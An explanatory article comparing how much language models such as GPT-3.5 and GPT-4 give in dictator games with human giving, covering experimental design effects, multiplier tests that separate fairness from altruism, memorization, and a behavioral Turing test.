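# How much language models give in dictator games, compared with people

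## The dictator game and what people do in it

The dictator game is an economics experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another, the recipient, who has no say. Economists and psychologists use it to study generosity and fairness. In recent years, researchers have given the same task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models give away close to half the money, while people on average give a good deal less. Interpreting that difference first requires knowing how people play, which varies considerably between slightly different versions of the game.

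### The rules and where they came from

Suppose an experimenter gives the dictator ten dollars, called the endowment or stake. The dictator can keep all of it or pass any part of it to the recipient, usually a stranger in another room. If the dictator passes three dollars, the dictator goes home with seven, the recipient with three, and the game ends. The giving rate is the amount given divided by the endowment, here 30%. A gift of five dollars is an equal split. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the word "game" a bit of a misnomer, since only one person makes a decision.

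A dictator who cared about nothing except their own money would keep the ten dollars. That is also why economists find a gift informative. In the older ultimatum game the recipient can turn the offer down, and then neither player gets anything, so even a thoroughly selfish player has a reason to offer a decent share. The danger is real. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, had Canadian students play for ten dollars, more than half of the students in each group would have refused $1.50. Take away the recipient's veto and this motive for generosity goes with it. The players are also anonymous and usually meet only once, so the dictator cannot hope for a favor in return. The usual reading is that whatever the dictator still gives comes from concern for the recipient, or for fairness. (There are rival readings, such as a wish not to look greedy,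 and some of the experiments below bear on them.)

The same 1986 paper contains the first dictator experiment. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate. The students could either split the money evenly or keep $18 and give the classmate $2. The researchers told them that eight randomly chosen pairs would actually be paid. Of the students, 122 (76%) chose the even split.

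Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, gave the game its modern form, in which the dictator can choose any division. They also ran the ultimatum game and found that players offered significantly different amounts in the two, so a taste for fairness could not by itself explain the ultimatum offers. In their ten-dollar dictator game, according to Bolton and colleagues' summary, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was three dollars. The limited choices in the Cornell experiment probably explain much of the drop in equal splits from 76% there to 20% here. A student at Cornell who wanted to give $5 out of $20 had to give either more or less.

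### The human benchmark

The standard reference for human giving is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 616 treatments from more than a hundred papers. A treatment is one version of an experiment, with its own rules and instructions. Dictators gave 28.35% of the endowment on average. Across 20,813 observations of individual choices, 36.11% of dictators gave nothing, 16.74% gave exactly half and 5.44% gave everything.

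That leaves 41.71% who did something else, and the published figures are enough to work out roughly how much they gave. Call their average giving rate *x*. The four groups together have to produce the overall mean:

0.3611 × 0 + 0.1674 × 50 + 0.0544 × 100 + 0.4171 × *x* = 28.35

The people who gave half contribute 8.37 points to the mean, and the people who gave everything contribute 5.44. The remaining 14.54 points have to come from the last group, so *x* is about 35%, a little over a third, or $3.50 out of ten dollars. (This is approximate, because the mean and the shares may not weight the experiments in quite the same way.)

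People vary widely around the 28% average. The largest group keeps everything, and a second cluster gives half. A model that always gave $2.80 out of $10 would match the human mean almost exactly but resemble hardly any human dictator.

### How far giving moves with the design

Engel's figures also average over very different experiments, and small changes in procedure can shift how much people give by more than the gap between people and many models.

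Anonymity is the best-known example. In a 1994 experiment that Bolton and colleagues describe, Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith made sure that not even the experimenter could know who had given what. Each of twelve dictators received an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper, took out ten items in private, and dropped the envelope into a common box. Two more dictators got envelopes with only paper in them, so an envelope without money didn't show that its dictator had kept the money. Two thirds of the dictators left no money, and fewer than 6% left half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that much of the giving in ordinary dictator games comes from concern about what others will think.

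Bolton and colleagues then tested the effect of the observing experimenter directly and found no sign of it. They attributed the differences between studies to the context that the written directions create. Lehtinen (2024) reports in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, a thesis that reviews the field, that Engel found a weak effect of hiding the dictator from the experimenter in pooled data, and only after controlling for repeated play. Anonymity between the two players has clearer effects. In *What's in a name*, Charness and Gneezy (2008) told some dictators the recipient's family name, and average giving rose from about 18% to 27%.

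Changing the list of options can affect giving even more. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, 17 of 24 students at the University of Maryland gave something. List then let other dictators take a dollar from the recipient, and changed nothing else. Only 16 of 46 gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, five of 50 gave anything. Someone who gives because they want the recipient to have more money has no reason to stop giving just because they could also take.

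List speculates that people infer from the options which social norm applies. If they can only give or give nothing, giving nothing is the meanest choice, and many people give a little to avoid it. When they can also take, giving nothing seems decent enough. This is a serious problem for treating gifts as a measure of altruism, though List's ordinary version had only 24 dictators, and the size of the effect depends on who is playing. Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, repeated the experiment at the University of Botswana with List's design and instructions and a stake of ten pula. Students there gave 45% in the ordinary version, compared with 27% in Maryland. They also gave less when they could take, but most still gave something.

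| What the dictator could do | Gave something, Maryland (List) | Gave something, Botswana (Drouvelis) |
|---|---|---|
| Only give | 71% | 92% |
| Give, or take a small fixed amount ($1 or 1 pula) | 35% | 64% |
| Give, or take as much as one could give | 10% | 64% |
| As in the row above, with money that both players had earned | 6% | not run |

Engel's analysis found no significant effect of an option to take. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran it in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, found the results robust except that the option to take significantly reduced giving. This option is easily confused with a change of description, in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) pooled 39 experiments of this second kind, with 7,262 decisions, and found that dictators leave the recipient more than they would give in the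 ordinary game.

The last row of the table shows a version in which List had both players earn their money by sorting mail for half an hour before the game. Two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, and only three of 47 gave anything. People seem to treat earned money as belonging to whoever earned it, whether that is themselves or the other player. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that when Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren combined earned money with anonymity and high stakes, dictators kept everything 97% of the time.

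Dictators give more, however, when the recipient is in need. Lehtinen reports from Engel's data that when the recipient is a charity or someone else who plainly deserves the money, the share of dictators who keep everything falls below 20% and the share who give everything away rises above 20%. In the pooled data as a whole, only about 5% give everything away.

The size of the stake tends to have little effect on giving, at least within the range that laboratories can afford. Forsythe and colleagues doubled the endowment from $5 to $10 and saw no change. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 studies that had varied the stake. Lehtinen reports its result for the dictator game as a small but significant fall in giving as the stake grows. The fall was much larger in an experiment Lehtinen describes in villages in Bangladesh,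 where dictators gave 25% of a sum worth a day's wages and 3.7% of a sum worth about five months' income.

Whether the money is real matters more for comparisons with language models, because a model never receives any, even if it is told it will. The best recent evidence comes from *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), which recruited British residents on Prolific, a website for online studies. In the main experiment, 1,195 people divided £1. Some knew they would be paid, some had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and some knew the payment was hypothetical. Average giving was about 42% in all three groups. More than 60% of the players gave half, and about 10% gave nothing.

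In a second experiment, with 308 people and £5 at stake, the groups did differ. Players who were certain of payment gave 31.4%, while those with hypothetical payment gave 41.1% and those with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%. The researchers suspect that £1 is too little for people to treat as real money.

A third experiment tested how people understood the word "hypothetical". In it, 299 players made the £5 decision without pay under one of three wordings. Players told that the payment was hypothetical put the chance of real money at 30% on average, even though there was none, and they gave £1.64 (33%). Those asked to imagine the situation gave £1.82 (36%), and those told outright that the money was not real gave £2.03 (41%). Only the difference between the first and last wordings was statistically significant. Two weeks earlier, however, players who saw the word "hypothetical"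 had given 41%. One difference was that players in the third experiment first had to estimate the chance of real payment, which may have made them think about real money.

Suppose a chat model gives 45%. That is 17 points above Engel's average, about 4 points above the unpaid British players with £5, and about the same as the students in Botswana. A fair comparison therefore needs a human sample that faced the same instructions as the model, with the same stake, options, description of the recipient and statement about payment. Even then, the result is a comparison with those particular people, since the Maryland and Botswana samples had the same instructions and were 19 points apart.

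### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the mean giving rate, but on its own it doesn't show how giving varies between people. Suppose there are two groups of 100 dictators, and each dictator has $10. In group A, everyone gives $3. In group B, 40 people give nothing and 60 give $5. Both groups give $300 in total, so both have a mean giving rate of 30%.

The share of equal splits and the share of zeros, meaning decisions to give nothing, also distinguish the two groups. Both shares are 0% in group A, while in group B 60% of decisions are equal splits and the other 40% are zeros.

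These two shares cover only two points on the scale, though, and a model could match people on both and still differ everywhere else. So researchers also measure the distance between whole distributions. One such measure is the earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein distance), which is the average amount by which the gifts in one group would have to change to turn it into the other group, moving them as little as possible. To turn A into B, 40 people have to lower their gift by $3 and 60 have to raise it by $2:

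0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.40

The distance is $2.40, or 24% of the endowment, even though the means are identical. Another common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two groups in the share of people who gave at most a given amount. Here the largest gap lies between $3 and $5. Everyone in group A gave at most $3, but only 40% of group B did, so the statistic is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

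Real data can show a milder version of this. In the £1 experiment of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, the paid and unpaid groups gave nearly the same amount on average, but the unpaid players clustered more tightly around the equal split and fewer of them gave everything away. Someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that payment made no difference.

### Language models as dictators

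A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. To have a model play the dictator, a researcher describes the game in writing, asks the model how much it gives, and reads the amount from the reply. A call is one such request and its reply.

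A base model is trained only to predict text. Asked to divide ten dollars, it might answer, or it might continue the prompt as though it came from an economics textbook. Post-training uses example answers and human or automated ratings to turn a base model into a chat model, the kind of assistant most people have used. If a chat model gives more than people do, the difference could come from the base model's training text or from post-training, and comparing the two models can help show which.

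The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or researcher places before the user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or "Decide as a selfish person would." It can change the model's answer a great deal, so experiments that use different system prompts count as different experiments, even with the same model.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If the model assigns a token probability *p*, then at temperature *T* the program draws it with a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. The lower the temperature, the more often the program picks the most likely token, and at temperature 0 it always does.

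The temperature setting matters a good deal for the measures above. Suppose a model must answer with a single number, and gives "5" (an equal split) a probability of 55% and "4" a probability of 45%. The same model splits equally in about 55 of 100 calls at temperature 1, about 60 at temperature 0.5, and all 100 at temperature 0. If a researcher reports that it always splits equally, while people do so only 17% of the time, part of that difference comes from the temperature setting.

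One hundred calls to one model are not equivalent to 100 subjects, because calls with the same prompt all draw on one fixed set of probabilities. The nearest human equivalent would be to ask one person 100 times and wipe their memory after each answer. When 100 people play the game, their gifts vary because each person has their own upbringing, income and idea of what is decent. Drouvelis therefore treats each subject as one independent observation, which is standard practice. A model's replies can vary too, but that variation is within one respondent, and the temperature setting can reduce it to zero.

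More calls do help with a narrow question, namely what this model does with this prompt at this temperature. They do not help with a broader one. Suppose that a model's average giving rate differs from one wording of the game to the next with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 10 percentage points, and that replies to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher wants the model's average across all reasonable wordings. With *w* wordings, chosen at random, and *n* calls for each, the typical error of the estimate is

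√(10²/*w* + 5²/(*w* × *n*))

One wording with 100 calls gives an error of about 10 points. Increasing that to a million calls would still leave an error of about 10 points, because extra calls shrink only the second term. Ten wordings with ten calls each also use 100 calls, but reduce the error to about 3.2 points.

The same arithmetic applies to claims about language models in general, with models in place of wordings, except that models from one company often share much of their training and so count for less than the same number of unrelated models. A significance test that treats every call as a separate subject leaves out the first term. With enough calls, almost any difference from people will be statistically significant, including one that would vanish if somebody rephrased the question. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for a trained disposition, meaning a stable tendency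 acquired in training that shows across wordings and situations, because 100 calls with a single prompt are a sample of one for that purpose.

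## GPT-3.5's equal split and what happens when giving has a price

In June 2023, Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, play the dictator game many times (*Playing games with GPT*, 2024). They compared its gifts with those of people in laboratory experiments. GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its endowment, and on average it gave more than the human dictators. It never kept everything, which is the most common choice among people.

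The prompt, which Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, reproduce, reads much like the instruction sheet of a laboratory experiment. The model is the "allocator" and has 10 euros. The recipient is a stranger who has nothing and whom the model will not knowingly meet. The model can transfer any amount from 0 to 10 euros, and the last line asks for the answer alone: "Just tell me the allocation, not your reasoning." The word "dictator" never appears, and nothing in the prompt asks the model to behave like a person. (The same study also had GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. There the prompt did ask the model to pretend to be human, and it cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.)

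In Engel's pooled human data, dictators gave 28.35% on average, and 63.89% of them gave something. Those who gave something therefore gave about 44% on average (28.35 / 0.6389). A model that never gave zero but otherwise gave as people do would also average 44%, but it would split equally only about 26% of the time (16.74 / 63.89). A model that gives half on nearly every call differs from people both in rarely giving zero and in splitting equally far more often. The missing zeros account for most of the difference between its mean and the human mean.

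### Three reasons to give half

Brookins and DeBacker interpreted GPT-3.5's gifts as a tendency toward fairness, but a gift of half could have several different causes.

The least flattering explanation is that half stands out. Economists call an answer that people choose for this reason a focal point. Phrases like "50/50" and "split it evenly" are common in training text, so when a prompt mentions 10 euros and two people, "5" may simply be a very likely next token. *PyGAAMAS*, a set of tests from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, asked models to divide $100, 30 times each. The median amount kept was $50 for GPT-4.5, Llama 3, Mistral-Small, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. *PyGAAMAS* suggests that this comes from biases in the training text, such as how often certain terms occur.

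They didn't test that explanation directly, but they did change the form of the answer by asking the models to write a short Python program that divides the money. GPT-4.5's program kept about 70%. The other models' programs still divided the money equally, so their even split is at least not just a habit of short replies.

Inequality aversion would also produce a gift of half. A dictator who dislikes unequal payoffs enough to pay to avoid them gives 5 euros because that leaves both players with 5.

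Or the dictator may be an altruist, someone who values the recipient's gain for its own sake. Suppose the dictator cares equally about both players, and a euro matters more to someone who has less. Then giving a euro does more good than keeping it, until each player has 5.

Repeating the ordinary game won't separate these causes, because each euro given is a euro received. Giving half the money therefore also equalizes the payoffs, and it is the altruist's best division too. An experimenter can separate the causes only by changing how much the recipient gets for each euro given up.

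### How a multiplier separates them

Suppose the experimenter multiplies whatever the dictator gives by a number *m* before handing it to the recipient. With *m* = 3, a gift of 1 unit costs the dictator 1 and brings the recipient 3. Let *s* be the giving rate, and measure all payoffs as fractions of the endowment. The dictator ends up with 1 − *s* and the recipient with *ms*. These are equal when

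1 − *s* = *ms*, so *s* = 1/(1 + *m*)

The formula gives one half in the ordinary game, where *m* is 1, and one quarter when *m* is 3. The more a gift is worth to the recipient, the less the dictator has to give to make the payoffs equal.

Whether an inequality-averse dictator would actually give this share depends on how strong the aversion is. The standard way to write it down comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who in 1999 proposed the following utility function for a player who receives *x* while the other player receives *y*:

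*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The number α measures how much the player minds having less than the other player, and β how much the player minds having more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time.

A dictator who has given nothing is ahead by the entire endowment. Giving one unit costs the dictator 1 and narrows the gap by 1 + *m*, because the dictator loses 1 and the recipient gains *m*. The narrower gap is worth β(1 + *m*) to the dictator, so giving is worthwhile if β(1 + *m*) > 1, or β > 1/(1 + *m*). The same is true of every unit until the payoffs are equal. The dictator stops there because another unit would cost 1 and leave the dictator behind by 1 + *m*, for a total loss of 1 + α(1 + *m*).

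This makes the choice all or nothing. If β is above 1/(1 + *m*), the dictator gives exactly 1/(1 + *m*). If β is below it, the dictator gives nothing. (If the two are equal, any gift between those amounts is as good as any other.)

This can be hard to spot in a group of people, because a higher multiplier lowers the threshold for giving as well as the size of the gift. With *m* = 3, someone only needs a β above ¼ to give, while the ordinary game requires a β above ½. Some people who keep everything in the ordinary game would therefore start to give, and the group's average gift could rise or fall. The prediction is more precise for a model that already gives half in the ordinary game. If inequality aversion is the reason, the model's β is at least ½, so it should give 1/(1 + *m*) at any multiplier above 1.

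Suppose the model has 10 units and *m* = 3, so the recipient gets three units for each one given. If the model gives half because half is a conspicuous number, it still gives 5, and ends up with 5 while the recipient gets 15. If it equalizes payoffs, it gives 2.5, and both get 7.5. If it maximizes the total payoff, it gives all 10, and the recipient gets 30.

Altruists can also give amounts between these. Suppose each player values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth twice as much, and the dictator maximizes the sum of the two values. The best share to give, *s*, then satisfies *s*/(1 − *s*) = *m*, so the dictator gives half in the ordinary game and 7.5 out of 10 when *m* is 3.

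| Reason for the gift | Each unit becomes ⅓ | Each unit becomes 1 | Each unit becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half is a conspicuous number | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inequality aversion | 7.5 if β is above ¾, otherwise 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Altruism with square-root values | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Concern for the total only | 0 | any amount | 10 |

The table helps distinguish altruism from inequality aversion, because an altruist gives more as giving becomes more effective, while someone who wants equal payoffs gives less.

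### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with a multiplier

Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, a more advanced OpenAI model, and added multipliers of this kind. They concluded that half was a focal point for GPT-3.5, and that Brookins and DeBacker had been wrong to interpret it as fairness. Altruism explained GPT-4o's decisions better than inequality aversion did.

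Inequality aversion therefore explained both models' giving poorly, although it seems the most natural explanation of an equal split. A dictator who gives half at *m* = 3 leaves the recipient with three times as much as they keep themselves. No inequality-averse dictator in Fehr and Schmidt's sense would do this, because every unit given beyond a quarter of the endowment costs the dictator money and makes the payoffs less equal.

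The result is convincing evidence that fairness doesn't explain GPT-3.5's equal split, but slightly less convincing evidence that the model picks half because it is a conspicuous number. The model could also be acting like an altruist who weighs both players equally and for whom the value of money grows with its logarithm instead of its square root. The multiplier then drops out of the calculation, so this altruist gives half at every *m*. Ruling this out would require a different change to the game, such as giving the recipient 5 units to start with. With *m* = 1, the altruist would then give 2.5 out of 10, while a model drawn to the conspicuous half would presumably still give 5.

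A more ordinary alternative explanation is bad arithmetic. To equalize payoffs at *m* = 3, a model has to solve 10 − *g* = 3*g*, where *g* is the gift, but Brookins and DeBacker's prompt forbids it to write out any reasoning. A model that prefers equal payoffs but has no room to calculate the right gift might well default to giving half.

The LIRIS tests suggest that this is possible even for stronger models. In one test, models were told what to aim for and then chose between four fixed divisions. GPT-4.5, when told to maximize the two players' total income, chose the division with the largest total only half of the time. When told to look after whichever player had less, DeepSeek-R1 chose the equal division in 3% of calls. The developers traced some of the errors to faulty arithmetic, such as treating 500 + 100 as more than 400 + 300. A simple check would be to ask the same model, in a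 separate call, which gift would leave both players with the same amount. If it can't answer, its gifts are weak evidence of whether it prefers equality.

The multiplier also matters for interpreting studies that don't use one. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to the choices of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models gave close to half, and the researchers concluded that nearly all were more averse to inequality than people typically are. Converted from logarithms, their estimates of the weight on being ahead (β above) run from about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4 to about 3.7 for OLMo 2, from the research institute AllenAI, with the exception of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at about 0.17. For people, they cite averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two weights.

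Those estimates are strange if taken literally. A dictator with a β above 1 would burn a dollar of their own to avoid being a dollar ahead, even though burning it does nothing for the recipient. Cook and colleagues didn't give the models the option of burning money, so nobody knows whether the models would do it.

The high estimates of β come from how the fit works. In the ordinary game, every β above ½ predicts a gift of half, so the best choice alone can't show whether β is 0.6 or 3.7. The fit also includes a random term that allows for some other replies, and it estimates the size of β from how tightly the replies cluster around half. But they would also cluster there if the model wrote 0.5 because it is a conspicuous number. With *m* fixed at 1, the data fit either a strong aversion to inequality or a tendency to write 0.5.

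Dodivers and Rafaï conclude that experiments of this kind should vary the parameters of the game. Other researchers have begun to do this. For example, a prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) offers $100 and multiplies each dollar given by four, so a gift of $20 would equalize the payoffs.

### Is the model just remembering the experiment?

A common objection to all of these experiments is that the models were trained on text about the game. The dictator game appears in textbooks and hundreds of papers, and a model that recognizes it might repeat that text instead of making anything like a choice. Cook and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models to justify their offers, as the models often referred to academic work on such games.

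A model answering from memory would give different amounts depending on what it remembered. If it recalled the textbook claim that a selfish dictator keeps everything, it would give nothing. If it went by the human average, it would give roughly 3 euros out of 10. If it reproduced the spread of human gifts, it would give half on some calls and, more often, nothing.

GPT-3.5 always gave something. If its replies had been random draws from Engel's distribution, the chance of no zeros in just 20 calls would have been 0.6389 to the power of 20, or about one in 8,000. A lower temperature wouldn't explain the absence of zeros either, since the replies would then concentrate on the most common human choice, which is zero. So GPT-3.5 was not reproducing the published results of the dictator game, at least not accurately.

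It might have been reproducing them inaccurately. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* tested a stronger model, GPT-4, on this kind of knowledge.

That 2023 paper asked GPT-4 to predict how people would divide the money in a range of published experiments. GPT-4 correctly predicted, for instance, that fewer people give half when they can also take money. But *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, by Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently underestimate how selfish people are and overestimate how altruistic they are. If GPT-3.5 had the same bias, it could have overestimated how much people give in dictator games.

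A model might also confuse the dictator game with the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse and people often offer close to half. In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, the recipient could refuse too, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so a refusal cost the dictator nothing. Even so, Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%, which is relevant to the ultimatum game but not to this one. Brookins and DeBacker's prompt never mentions accepting or refusing, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

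One way to test whether memory affects how much models give is to disguise the game. Cook and colleagues rewrote theirs as a problem about a currency trader who holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. A trader who wants the most money should offer no discount, just as a selfish dictator should give nothing. The models' offers moved toward zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell all the way to zero. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers think the disguise works at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature.

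That may be so, but the disguise removes any reason to be generous as well as the resemblance to a famous experiment. Few people think a currency trader owes a bank half of a position, so a person who gives $5 to a stranger in a laboratory could refuse the bank a discount without being inconsistent. A model that had learned when people expect each other to share would change its answer in the same way, even if it had learned nothing about the dictator game.

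Adding a multiplier *m* changes only the payoffs, and the model still decides how much to give a stranger. This makes it a better test of one kind of memorization, where the model has stored "half" as the answer to this sort of question. Such a model would give half whatever the multiplier. If a model's gifts change systematically with *m*, a single remembered number can't fully explain them.

The multiplier therefore doesn't show why GPT-3.5 gives half. It would give 5 out of 10 every time whether it was repeating a remembered answer or choosing 5 because that number stands out. In a language model, these two explanations may not be very different, since both depend on which number tends to follow this kind of text.

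A model that changes its gift could still be drawing on things it has read. Economists have run multiplier games with people, and a model could have picked up the general idea that it is good to give when giving does a lot of good. Unusual numbers would make it harder to copy a specific answer. With 51 units and *m* = 2, for example, equal payoffs require a gift of 17, which a model is unlikely to produce unless it has worked it out. Unusual numbers wouldn't rule out a general rule learned from text, but a rule that a model applies correctly to games it has never seen is much closer to a trained disposition than to a memory of an experiment.

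## Chatbots compared with a large pool of human players

Brookins and DeBacker compared GPT-3.5's gifts with results from human experiments, each with its own instructions and stakes. Mei, Xie and colleagues made a closer comparison in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), where versions of ChatGPT played six economic games under the same instructions as tens of thousands of human players. A longer preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023), contains the methods and the results for each game.

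### The players and the prompt

The human decisions come from MobLab Classroom, an online platform for running economics experiments with students. Between 2015 and 2023, 88,595 people in 59 countries played the games there. Most were college or high school students, and more than half of the sessions took place in the United States. (These figures cover all the games together, so fewer people played the dictator game.)

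The researchers tested OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played every role 30 times, each time in a new conversation, at temperature 1 and with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

The dictator prompt begins "Hi, let's play a game." In the game it describes, the model is paired with another player and decides how to divide $100, and the other player simply receives the choice. The model must give one specific amount in square brackets. Unlike Brookins and DeBacker's prompt, this one doesn't mention that the other player is a stranger or has nothing.

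### A Turing test for decisions

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues replaced the conversation with a decision and the interrogator with a calculation:

1. Draw one of the chatbot's decisions at random.
2. Draw one human decision at random.
3. Check how common each decision is among the human players. The more common one wins, and equally common decisions tie.
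4. Repeat this many times, and count wins, ties and losses.

For comparison, the researchers also matched random people against each other, which gives equal numbers of wins and losses apart from random variation. A chatbot does well if its decisions win or tie more often than a random person's.

This test rewards choosing an amount that many people choose. Suppose ten people have $10 each. Three give nothing, two give $5, and the other five give $1, $2, $3, $4 and $10. A machine that always gives $5 loses to the three who give nothing, because their choice is more common. It ties with the two who give $5 and beats the other five, because only one person chose each of those amounts. The machine therefore wins 50% of the time and loses 30%.

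| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Machine that always gives $0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Machine that always gives $5 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Machine that always gives $3 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The ten people give $3 on average. The machine in the last row matches that mean exactly but never wins. A machine that gave each amount exactly as often as the ten people do would score only as well as a random person, and worse than the machine that always gives $5. A machine scores well on this test by making typical decisions, and it can do that every time without resembling people as a group.

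### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave

GPT-4 gave $50 in all 30 sessions. GPT-3.5 most often gave $30, and its gifts ranged from $20 to $80, with a standard deviation of $13.50. The free website version of ChatGPT behaved much like GPT-3.5 and gave $33.80 on average, while the paid version split the money equally every time, like GPT-4.

| Dictator | Mean gift out of $100 | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
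| People | $25.68 | 39.7% | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | $35.17 | 14.3% | 10.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | $50.00 | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |

GPT-3.5's mean is less than $10 above the human mean, while GPT-4's is more than $24 above it. Yet GPT-4 beats a random person more often than it loses, and GPT-3.5 loses three quarters of the time. As in the small example, this happens because GPT-3.5 usually gives close to the human average, an amount few people choose.

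GPT-4's scores also indicate roughly how the people played. GPT-4 always gives $50, so it ties with people who also gave $50, about 21% of them. It loses to people whose choice was more common than that, about 34%. They must all have made the same choice, because two choices that were each more common than 21% would add up to more than 34%. That choice was almost certainly to give nothing. (If the researchers grouped neighboring amounts together, these shares include people who gave nearly $50 or nearly nothing.) Both shares are close to those in Engel's pooled data, where 17% split equally and 36% gave nothing.

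Across all the games, GPT-4 won 45.2% of comparisons and lost 31.3%, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%. Mei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passes this version of the Turing test and GPT-3.5 fails it. GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the first round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people.

These results depend on a judge who knows how people behave but knows nothing about the machine. A judge who also knew that GPT-4 always gives $50 would be right about 90% of the time. In about 79% of pairs the person gave some other amount, so the judge could identify the machine with certainty. In the other 21% both gifts would be $50 and the judge would have to guess. Mei and colleagues mention such a test, but consider it further from Turing's idea because the interrogator would need to know the machine's habits in advance.

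The results for GPT-3.5 are also hard to reconcile with Brookins and DeBacker's. It tended to give half in their experiment but gave about a third here. The two prompts differ in currency, stake and wording, and small changes to the prompt used here also changed how much GPT-3.5 gave. When Mei and colleagues added "Please explain your choice," its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20, and its most common gift became $50. When they added that a game host hands the model the $100, it gave $41.70 on average.

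The researchers interpret the second change as the effect of a witness, which would resemble people's greater generosity when others can see them. But the added sentence also describes the money as a windfall, and people give more of a windfall than of money they earned. The evidence for any effect is also fairly weak, because the p-value is 0.046 and the study made many such comparisons.

GPT-4 gave $50 with or without either sentence. Its equal split therefore looks more like a trained disposition than anything GPT-3.5 did, although the two sentences are small changes to a single game. The results also don't show whether GPT-4 cares about fairness or just tends to write "$50."

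### How much weight the other player gets

Mei and colleagues also estimated what goal would best explain the chatbots' choices in the games. They assumed that a player tries to maximize

*U* = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1. A player with *b* = 1 is selfish, one with *b* = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with *b* = ½ cares equally about both.

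For each value of *b*, the researchers worked out the highest *U* a player could expect against human partners, and how far the player's actual choice fell short. A dictator with *b* = 0.6, for example, could get a *U* of 60 by keeping all $100. Giving $50 produces 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50, which is one sixth less. The researchers squared these shortfalls and averaged them over all the games. The *b* with the smallest average was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. The researchers conclude that the chatbots act as if they were maximizing the average of the two players' payoffs.

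The dictator game can't support that conclusion. When *b* is ½, every way of dividing $100 gives a *U* of 50, so a dictator who keeps everything fits that value as well as one who gives half. People's choices in this game also fit ½ best, even though about a third of the players apparently gave nothing.

The researchers recognize that this formula ignores how the total is divided, so they also tried one with square roots:

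*U* = (*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)²

With equal weights, this describes the altruist with square-root values in the multiplier example above. If *s* is the share given, the best choice in the dictator game satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = ((1 − *b*)/*b*)²

For the dictator game, Mei and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people. With these values, the formula implies gifts of 50%, 34% and 21%, fairly close to the actual averages of 50%, 35% and 26%. The estimates are therefore mostly another way of stating how much each gave, and can't explain why they gave it.

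The trust game is a better test of whether chatbots maximize the combined payoff, because the total amount of money can grow. One player, the investor, has $100 and can send any part of it to a second player, the banker. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the banker decides how much to return. The total is largest when the investor sends all $100. GPT-4 most often sent $50, apparently never more, and GPT-3.5 sent $36 on average, so the chatbots did not maximize the combined payoff.

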